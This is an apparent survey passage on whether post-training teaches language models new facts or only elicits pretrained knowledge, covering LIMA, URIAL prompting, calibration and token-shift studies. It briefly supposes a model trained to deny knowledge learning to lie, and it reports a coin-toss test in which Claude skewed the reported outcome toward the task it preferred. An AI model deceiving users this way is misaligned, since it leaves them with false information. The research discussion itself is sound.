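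One experiment they cite shows how this could affect factual answers. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. The bird names contained no information about the number of states. The natural explanation is that the training made the model more likely to answer as a nineteenth-century speaker would, though the current number, 50, was presumably still stored in the model.

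They also imagine a model that has learned two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob doesn't know the answer, although the model's weights still hold it.

As in fiction, a wrong answer can also come from real ignorance. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the right figure. The behavioural claim attributes a base model's errors to the character it is writing. Marks and colleagues think that some of assistants' stranger mistakes, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry", are the underlying model's own. We can't tell from a single wrong answer which kind of error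 it is.

Researchers disagree about how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views. At one end, the network is a neutral engine that only runs the simulation. At the other, nicknamed the "shoggoth" view, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. An intermediate view holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Marks and colleagues don't choose between these views, but some of their results count against the idea that an assistant is still purely a predictor of text. In one test, a person offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless maths task if a coin lands heads and a task about poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. Asked to continue the person's words announcing the result, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of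 this test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The coin toss is not part of the Assistant's reply, so selecting a character for the replies would not by itself explain the bias.

The stricter view also requires that post-training teach almost nothing new, and the evidence Marks and colleagues cite on this is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect the case for treating post-training as elicitation to weaken as developers do more post-training. However, both studies concern skills, and a model could learn chess in post-training while getting nearly all its facts from pretraining.

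### What the probabilities show

A base model's probabilities offer another way to look for knowledge that its text doesn't show. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct about 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $N$ predictions into groups by confidence and compute

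$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert,$$

where group $m$ has $n_m$ predictions, average accuracy $\text{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_m$. If half the predictions have a confidence of 90% but are right 70% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 60% and are right 60% of the time, the error is 10 percentage points.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found that none was well calibrated. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's larger base models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples.

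The lettered options were essential to this result. Without them, a model has to divide its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and every other wording of the same answer, as well as continuations that aren't answers. Accuracy and calibration both fell when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose too rarely. Comparing a few concrete answers is evidently easier for a model than judging that all of them are wrong.

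Post-training usually worsens a model's calibration but changes its accuracy much less. OpenAI found that the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. Its report is also the standard reference for the loss of calibration. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), this loss occurs even when accuracy improves. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured both effects in six pairs of open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The table gives averages over the six pairs, in percentage points.

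| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 68.1 | 6.2 |
| Assistant, plain prompt | 71.8 | 19.3 |
| Assistant, chat format | 72.9 | 22.0 |

On these questions the base models scored less than five points below their assistant versions, without being given any solved examples. This fits the behavioural claim well, but only for recognising an answer in a list, which is easier than recalling it.

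The same researchers found that assistants were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation than when the user supplied the same answer. The gap averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. A model's confidence, like its answers, therefore depends partly on the role it is playing.

Post-training can damage a model's calibration without destroying the underlying information. Kadavath and colleagues largely restored calibration in their own RLHF models by raising the temperature to 2.5, which makes a model's probabilities less extreme. For example, probabilities of 99% and 1% become about 86% and 14%. Changing the temperature never alters which option comes first, and the same setting worked on three tests, so these models had kept much of the base model's information in an exaggerated form. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive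 reinforcement learning might do damage that no such adjustment can undo.

The effect of post-training on calibration also depends on the type of training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the measurements to questions without answer options. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with under a billion parameters. In one family of models, supervised fine-tuning did little harm to calibration, but further training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses made the model badly overconfident. Their theory predicts this difference because supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective as pretraining.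 By contrast, *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports a method that uses the model's own confidence as the reward and improves calibration.

Their explanation of why base models are calibrated starts from the pretraining objective. Suppose that when a model gives its most likely answer a 70% probability, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers in those cases would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining should teach the model such a simple correction. To make it, the model must be able to tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer, but it doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

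### Knowledge in degrees

Calibration suggests that a base model's knowledge comes in degrees. If a model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and half the time when its confidence is 50%, it must have information that separates the two groups of questions. Now suppose a base model gives the right birthday a probability of 60%, and post-training raises this to 97%. The assistant looks far more knowledgeable when judged by sampled answers, although both models rank the same date first. Some of what looks like new knowledge in an assistant could come from raising the probability of the answer the base model already ranked first, which also makes the model more confident when that answer is wrong.

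But good calibration doesn't prove that a model knows anything in particular. A model that assigns 25% to every option on a four-option test is perfectly calibrated but knows none of the answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that spreads its probability evenly over all plausible texts also gets a perfect score on their measure of calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between base models' calibration and their accuracy, so a small model can be well calibrated mostly by being appropriately unsure. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived the minimum error rate for calibrated models on facts without a pattern, such as birthdays.

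A model's confidence can also reflect how hard a question looks. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and acknowledged that a model might do this by learning which questions are hard in general. To test this, they compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so the predictions depended at least partly on what each model had learned.

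Finally, pretraining fits a model's probabilities to text, and some of that text is false. If 70% of the passages that discuss broken mirrors continue with seven years of bad luck, a perfect predictor of those passages gives that continuation a probability of 70%, regardless of what it has learned about whether broken mirrors cause bad luck. The model's probabilities are a guide to what it has learned about the truth only when the prompt makes a true answer the likely continuation.

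## Getting answers from a base model by prompting alone

The most direct way to test the elicitation premise is to improve a base model's prompt without changing its weights. Any fact in its answers must then come from the weights or the prompt, and anyone can check the prompt. A related method compares the base model with the assistant model trained from it, token by token, to find where in an answer the two differ.

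### Comparing the models token by token

Lin and colleagues made this comparison on 1,000 instructions. It has three steps:

1. The assistant writes an answer, taking its most probable token at every position.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and everything the assistant has written so far, and ranks all the possible next tokens by probability.
3. The researchers look up the rank of the token that the assistant chose. They call the position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if it ranked it second or third, and shifted if it ranked it lower.

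On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. Lin and colleagues reported that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted across three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, slightly less than the 7.8% left over from those averages. One of the three assistants was trained with RLHF, and the other two only with supervised fine-tuning.

The shifted tokens mostly related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried information were mostly unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model's top choices included "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's weight and length. The differences also shrank as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the assistant's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

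*The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to models trained on reasoning problems and got similar figures for supervised fine-tuning, with 78.9% of positions unshifted and 5.5% shifted. Reinforcement learning shifts far fewer positions, though in mathematical reasoning, changing one or two tokens can determine whether the model solves the problem.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge in an assistant's answers comes predominantly from the base model. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the base model is continuing text that the assistant wrote. Suppose the assistant answers a yes-or-no question with "No" and 99 tokens of reasons. The base model would have started with "Yes", but after "No" it would pick the same tokens as the assistant. 99% of positions would then count as unshifted, although the two models give opposite answers.

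A fact can also look unshifted because the assistant has already stated it. Once "Chihuahua" has appeared, the base model can copy it. We should therefore expect some of the decline in shifts over an answer even if the base model knew nothing about dogs. A better count would include only the tokens where a fact first appears.

### Letting the base model write most of the answer

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) tested more directly whether a few tokens are enough. A large base model writes the answer, but whenever the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4, a much smaller assistant model supplies one word before the base model continues. The assistant supplied only about 10% of the tokens.

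The method relies on base models giving their top token a low probability where an assistant would write something different. On a set of school maths problems, when Llama-2-70b's top token had a probability below 0.1, it differed from the assistant version's top token more than 90% of the time.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers to MMLU's four-option questions.

| Model family | Large base model | Small assistant | The two combined | Large assistant |
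|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 26.6 | 40.9 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-2 | 17.7 | 57.5 | 66.8 | 75.1 |
| OLMo | 22.5 | 31.6 | 41.3 | 49.8 |

Two of the base models scored below the 25% that random guessing would give, so they must often have failed to choose an answer at all. In every family, the small assistant and the large base model together did much better than either model alone, so the base model presumably supplied many of the answers. When Fei and colleagues varied the sizes of the Gemma-2 models, a larger assistant barely helped but a larger base model helped a lot. This is what the behavioural claim predicts, if the assistant contributes the manner of answering and the base model contributes the knowledge.

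But the combination still scored more than eight points below the large assistant in two of the three families. The method also can't fully separate how to phrase an answer from what the answer is, since a base model may be unsure about a fact as well as about how to begin a sentence. Fei and colleagues report that most of the inserted words were formatting or transitions, such as "Great" or "Here", but the small assistant may sometimes have supplied the word that determined the answer.

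### A prompt in place of post-training

With a prompt alone, the base model has to generate every token itself. Lin and colleagues designed a prompt called URIAL, which is the same for every question. It begins with a system prompt that describes in general terms how a helpful, honest and polite AI assistant behaves. Next come three example questions with answers, about types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating their rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. In the last example, the assistant declines and suggests lawful alternatives.

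The researchers wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT. A typical answer acknowledges the question, goes through numbered points and ends with a short summary. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long, which is far too short to contain the facts needed to answer hundreds of unrelated questions.

They tested it on 1,000 instructions drawn from nine existing datasets. GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to the other 200 instructions, which were harmful. To check the grading, people compared pairs of answers, and their preferences agreed with the GPT-based judgments 87.8% of the time.

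| Model | Factuality | Average of all six grades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, simple template | 3.14 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL | 4.16 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (assistant) | 4.26 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b, URIAL | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct (assistant) | 4.29 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b, simple template | 3.78 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70b, URIAL | 4.65 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat (assistant) | 4.54 | 4.67 |

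For Llama-2-7b, the prompt closed about nine tenths of the gap in factuality. The other two base models got higher grades than their assistant versions. The choice of examples mattered little, since a different set of three gave Mistral-7b an average of 4.64. The style of the examples mattered more. Examples with plain, brief answers raised Llama-2-7b's factuality only to 3.56.

In one case, the base model Mistral-7b, prompted with URIAL, correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, while its assistant version, Mistral-7b-Instruct, answered that Facebook had not changed its name.

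These results are good evidence for the elicitation premise, but the factuality grade is a rough measure. GPT-4 grades each answer as a whole and may be influenced by polished writing, and an answer can avoid errors by saying little. Many of the instructions asked for advice or creative writing, which involve few facts. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

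### How much the hints give away

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, set a stricter goal, which was to get a base model to write what its own assistant would have written. They used 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families, with 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended ones. They measured the similarity of two answers $A$ and $B$, treated as sets of word stems, as

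$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of stems in both answers divided by the number in either. Even two answers by the same assistant to the same question share only some of their words. For Llama-2-chat on the disputed questions, the average similarity was 0.36, and this was the target.

The next table shows how close the base model came on those questions as the prompts gave it more help. The similarity score is for the closest of five attempts, and GPT-4 again graded factuality.

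| Prompt for Llama-2-7b | Similarity to the assistant | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| URIAL | 0.24 | 3.64 |
| URIAL's questions, answered by the assistant | 0.26 | 4.01 |
| The assistant's answers to similar questions | 0.27 | 4.02 |
| URIAL's questions, answered by the assistant, plus hints | 0.31 | 4.09 |

Llama-2-chat scored 4.26 for factuality. With hints, the base model also reached a similarity of 0.33 on the open-ended questions, against a target of 0.34. Lake and colleagues conclude that prompting can recover an assistant's behaviour from its base model.

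However, the hints give away much of the answer. Each one is GPT-4's summary of the answer the assistant had already given to the test question. In the prompt's example on renewable energy, the hint names all ten energy sources that the answer then describes. A base model only has to expand on a hint like this, so the results with hints are poor evidence that it knew the answer.

The hints made little difference. Without them, the base model still achieved most of the increase from 0.11 to 0.31, and its factuality was only 0.07 lower than with them. The rows without hints are the ones that support the elicitation premise.

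The comparison also favors the base model by setting its best of five attempts against an average for the assistant. Averaged over all five attempts, the base model's similarity with hints was only 0.25. The similarity score also measures only shared words, so two biographies could score high and still disagree about every date.

Lake and colleagues also found that a single answer from an assistant often combines useful information that the base model gives only across several attempts. This suggests that the base model can produce each piece, but not reliably.

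### Newer models and harder tests

Prompting looks weaker compared with newer assistants. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. They had access to the base version of GPT-4, which few outside researchers have been able to study.

| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, assistant | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, assistant |
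|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted base model scored higher than the assistant on the first turn only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Lin and colleagues had also tested. For Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, the assistant led by at least one point on the first turn and by much more on the second.

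Part of the second-turn gap came from the prompt, whose examples all stopped after one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the assistant version. Adding more examples helped on the first turn, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. Searching for the best extra examples worked better, raising the first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with the assistant's 8.27. But the search chose examples by their effect on MT-Bench, so some of that gain may not carry over to other tests.

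Other results from the same experiments support the behavioural claim. When the sampling program always took the most probable token and penalized repetition, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Much of URIAL's apparent success therefore came from these settings, which give the model no new facts.

Zhao and colleagues also removed the questions from URIAL and kept only the answers. Mistral-7B-v0.2 then scored 6.94, almost as high as the 6.99 it scored with the full prompt. When they paired each answer with the wrong question, the model's score fell to 5.04. The examples seem to work by showing the model what a good answer looks like, and they lower the score when their answers don't address the question.

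MT-Bench covers writing, coding and maths as well as factual questions, so the remaining gap may not be a gap in knowledge. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) applied Lin and colleagues' test to newer models and reported factuality separately.

| Model | Simple template | URIAL | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 4.02 | 4.57 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.92 | 4.24 | 4.39 |
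| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.20 | 2.79 | 3.92 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.79 | 2.86 | 3.15 |

URIAL closed about two thirds of the gap for EuroLLM 9B but little more than a third for Llama 3.1 8B. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that this is partly because the Llama assistants, unlike the EuroLLM ones, were also trained on human preferences. That training might have improved the models' recall of facts or taught them to write answers that a grader finds more accurate, but the grades can't show which. Grades also fell more with prompting than with post-training when the researchers moved from English to Spanish and French.

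A failed prompt also doesn't show that a model lacks a fact. Fei and colleagues tested three large base models on 11 standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, comparing the URIAL examples with their own method, in which a small assistant model supplies occasional words. Llama-2-70b averaged 47.6% with URIAL and 57.9% with their method, while OLMo-7b averaged 16.2% with URIAL and 40.8% with their method. The URIAL prompt had made OLMo-7b treat harmless questions as unsafe and refuse them, so it got none of the questions about coin flips right.

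### Assistant text in the pretraining data

All these experiments treat a base model as a predictor of ordinary text, but developers now often include assistant-style text in a base model's training. The documentation is unusually complete for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released all the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, both part of base-model training.

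The midtraining data includes about 1.45 million examples from Tülu 3, a collection built for supervised fine-tuning, and 14.8 million from Flan, an older instruction dataset. Together they make up about 6% of the midtraining tokens. The Tülu 3 examples alone outnumber InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning prompts by more than a hundred to one. The data also contains step-by-step reasoning written by other models. Ettinger and colleagues say they included this material to prepare for post-training.

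The developers also tried adding the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The resulting models kept writing these markers in their answers, and the score on a test of school maths fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. The developers then replaced the markers with blank lines, so the finished base model processes a conversation with an assistant like any other plain text.

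Other base models behave as if they had similar training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 maths questions with no added text. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, and the researchers called it "a nearly pure base model". They suspect that the Qwen2.5 models had trained on questions joined to their answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) gives a similar explanation, noting that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included question-answer pairs written by an earlier Qwen assistant.

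For many models, nobody outside the company can check what the training data contained. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on the output of other language models. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such output.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, showed that training data can determine how a base model responds to a prompt. In Olmo 3's midtraining data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples begin with "Okay", and starting the base model's answer with that word greatly improves its maths. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the data and retrained the model from an intermediate point. When its answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2%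 of the problems in a maths test, up from 2.4% without the edit.

A further edit replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. After this change, "Okay" led the model to write a new question instead of solving the one it had, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. This is strong evidence that a prompt works by indicating what kind of document the model is in.

Assistant data in pretraining is compatible with the behavioural claim, since a fact learned in midtraining is in the base model's weights before post-training begins. But it makes the claim easier to satisfy, because some training that once counted as post-training now happens earlier. A recent base model's good answers are therefore weak evidence about what a model trained only on ordinary text could do.

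The Olmo 3 developers partly answered how much the extra data adds to a base model's knowledge by training on two midtraining mixes with the same number of tokens, one with the instruction data and reasoning examples and one without. Including this data raised the average score from 43.1 to 48.7 on maths tasks, but only from 66.7 to 68.1 on tasks that require writing an answer to a question. GPT-3's gains from few-shot prompting provide evidence free of modern assistant data, since OpenAI trained that model before assistants like ChatGPT existed.

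## How little data and information it takes to make an assistant

A prompt has room for only a few examples, so a base model that still performs worse than its assistant version may just need more examples of how to answer, which supervised fine-tuning provides. If a base model becomes a good assistant after training on very little text, most of the facts it knows must have come from pretraining, because the text can hardly have supplied them all. The strength of this argument depends on how researchers judge the assistant and how much information a small amount of text can hold.

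### LIMA and its 1,000 examples

The superficial alignment hypothesis comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper written mostly at Meta AI. The researchers reasoned that if alignment mainly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model. To test this, they trained LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with good responses, and used no reinforcement learning. They called the resulting assistant LIMA.

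The examples totaled about 750,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues took 600 of them from the advice sites Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing instruction dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but uniform responses, so they excluded, for example, Stack Exchange answers written in the first person.

They then gave 300 new prompts to LIMA and five other assistants. Crowd workers compared two answers at a time and said which was better, or that neither was significantly better. The workers rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

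LIMA also beat Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. This comparison is more informative than the one with GPT-4 because LIMA and Alpaca 65B started from the same LLaMA base model. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the model's helpfulness, as graded by ChatGPT, but using better and more varied examples did.

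LIMA's 1,000 training examples each contained a single exchange, and the model lost track of the user's request within three exchanges in 6 out of 10 test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 example dialogues and trained again, excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues are very unlikely to have taught a model to converse from scratch, so the base model must already have had most of the ability. But keeping to a conversation is largely a matter of behaviour, which both sides expect post-training to change.

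### What preference ratings leave out

The 43% figure counts ties as successes. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critique on LessWrong, separated the ties from the wins. The table gives percentages.

| LIMA compared with | LIMA better | Neither | Other better | LIMA's estimated share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 64 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 54 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 45 |
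| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 34 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 29 |

The last column shows estimates of how the ties would have split, assuming that preferences follow a bell curve with ties in a band around the middle. By these estimates, LIMA lost clearly to GPT-4. Another complaint in the critique is that the paper reports no benchmark tests. One commenter replied that human ratings are probably better than most benchmarks, whose questions may be faulty or have leaked into training data, and that GPT-4 was the hardest available opponent.

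This dispute is about how good LIMA was, and preference ratings can't show where its knowledge came from. LIMA and GPT-4 were built from different base models, so LIMA could have lost because its base model, LLaMA, learned fewer facts in pretraining, or because 1,000 fine-tuning examples brought out too few of the facts it had learned. Raters also respond to clarity, length and tone, not only accuracy. To test the premise that fine-tuning adds no new facts, one would ask the same base model factual questions before and after fine-tuning and check the answers.

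Another commenter thought such tests were irrelevant because alignment training was very unlikely to improve scores on a knowledge test like MMLU. But the hypothesis also predicts no improvement, so an unchanged score would have been good evidence for it.

Raters can also miss errors in fluent text. In one conversation printed in the paper, LIMA wrote about Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon. When asked to rewrite the passage as an imagined eyewitness account, it had Buzz Aldrin step out before Armstrong.

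LIMA does support the storage premise, but the evidence is in what its training examples cover, not in its ratings. When someone asked how to make shakshuka, a dish of eggs and tomatoes, LIMA gave a plausible recipe. Unless one of the 1,000 examples covered shakshuka, the model must have learned about the dish in pretraining. The same goes for nearly everything else it got right on subjects the examples left out.

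### Style without facts

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that a model's ratings can be much higher than its knowledge warrants. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on more than 80,000 of ChatGPT's responses, most of them from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

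The researchers also measured accuracy on Natural Questions, the set of factual questions that GPT-3's developers had used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no solved examples in the prompt. ChatGPT itself scored 31%.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

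Training on the conversations made the models much more convincing but less factually accurate. They had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer used a list 83% of the time. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, an imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was wrong throughout.

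The models may have lost accuracy only because they learned to write in paragraphs, while the test requires an exact match with a short answer. The fall therefore doesn't show that they forgot facts. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the fall to a mismatch between the conversational training data and the tests.

These results undermine LIMA's evidence but support the premise that fine-tuning adds no new facts. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of responses from a better-informed model added no measurable factual knowledge, whereas using larger base models steadily raised scores. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities, and that fine-tuning trains the model "to extract its own knowledge".

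The last column of the table is harder to interpret. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test, and training on these raised accuracy by five to seven points. The models may have learned to give short answers, which would be a change in behaviour. They may also have picked up some of the tested facts from ChatGPT's answers.

### Gains that continue after the style is right

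Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to predict that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, for maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ as a power law:

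$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by $10^{1/5}$, or about 1.6, taking a model from 30% to about 48%. The pattern has to flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but within the range they tested it had not.

To see what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort each model's errors. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling. They also report that total errors track reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors. But in maths the two correlations are nearly the same ($r^2$ of 0.98 and 0.93) and seem to have been calculated from only four stages of training, so the early disappearance of formatting errors is better evidence.

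They also ran the comparison that was missing from the LIMA paper. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o then chose between the two models' answers, using the comparison prompt from the LIMA paper. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. SubQA has two-step questions, such as which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. (She was Shirley Temple.)

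| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | LIMA version preferred | Task version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got about 85% of the problems wrong. This makes it hard to treat a win rate as evidence of what a model knows or can do.

The continuing gains are evidence against the claim that a handful of examples brings out everything a base model can do. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning creates abilities, because further training could also make an existing ability more reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both possibilities, writing that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

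### News from after pretraining

In an experiment on facts in the same paper, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote a direct question about each. One question was which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They tested the base model and a version they fine-tuned on 2,700 older questions, a third of which required more than one step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the direct questions.

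| Condition | Base model | Model trained on older questions |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 | 32 |
| After fine-tuning on the events | 65 | 81 |
| With the event stated in the prompt | 49 | 86 |

The bottom row shows the clearest case of a behavioural failure. The base model got about half the questions wrong even with the relevant event in its prompt, so missing knowledge can't explain the errors. Training on questions unrelated to the news removed most of them.

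The top row supports the same conclusion. The fine-tuning data contained none of the events, yet accuracy rose from 8% to 32%. Raghavendra and colleagues treat both scores as poor, which is expected for models that had not seen the news. But the extra correct answers probably came from the base model's weights and from educated guesses. Miley Cyrus, for example, is a reasonable guess for a popular singer even without the 2023 figures.

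The middle row shows that supervised fine-tuning can also add facts. The direct questions were the training prompts, so a model could do well on them by memorising the wording. Separate two-step questions, such as one about the singer's father, partly guard against this, and the base model's accuracy on those rose from 12% to 37%. The no-new-facts premise is therefore false if it means that fine-tuning can't teach facts. It could still be true of ordinary post-training, which is rarely meant to teach news.

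### Counting bits instead of examples

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that LIMA's supporters and critics lacked a common measure. Their own is task complexity, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches score $\delta$ on task $T$ using the model's weights $\theta$. Without the weights, the program has to do everything itself, and its length is $C(T_\delta)$. The information the model contains about the task is the difference:

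$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

In the researchers' version, the superficial alignment hypothesis holds that many useful tasks need a long program without the pretrained model but only a short one with it. For example, if the best program for translating English into French took 10 billion bits without a model and 4,000 bits with one, the model would contain nearly all the information needed. The researchers measure only the second number because nobody knows how to estimate the first well.

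They built three types of program, each based on an argument that earlier researchers had made for the hypothesis.

| What the program stores | How it adapts the model | Where it worked best |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt, with examples as in URIAL | Puts the prompt before each question | Shortest programs |
| Some training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them, then asks the question | Medium lengths |
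| A small set of extra weights | Adds them to the model | Longest programs |

The programs compress text using the model's own predictions, which matters for the behavioural claim. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. Text that the model already predicts well therefore takes fewer bits than a fact to which it gives a low probability.

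The count excludes the standard software libraries the program uses and the work of finding the program. For a small set of extra weights, only the size counts, even if training them took hundreds of thousands of examples. A short program therefore shows that the model needed little information, though the developers may have needed a lot of data to find it.

The researchers used two base models from the Olmo 3 family and a smaller one, SmolLM3. In most experiments, they used the version of each model from the end of the first stage of training. For Olmo 3, this was before midtraining, which adds assistant-style data, so these versions are closer to plain text predictors than the finished base models are.

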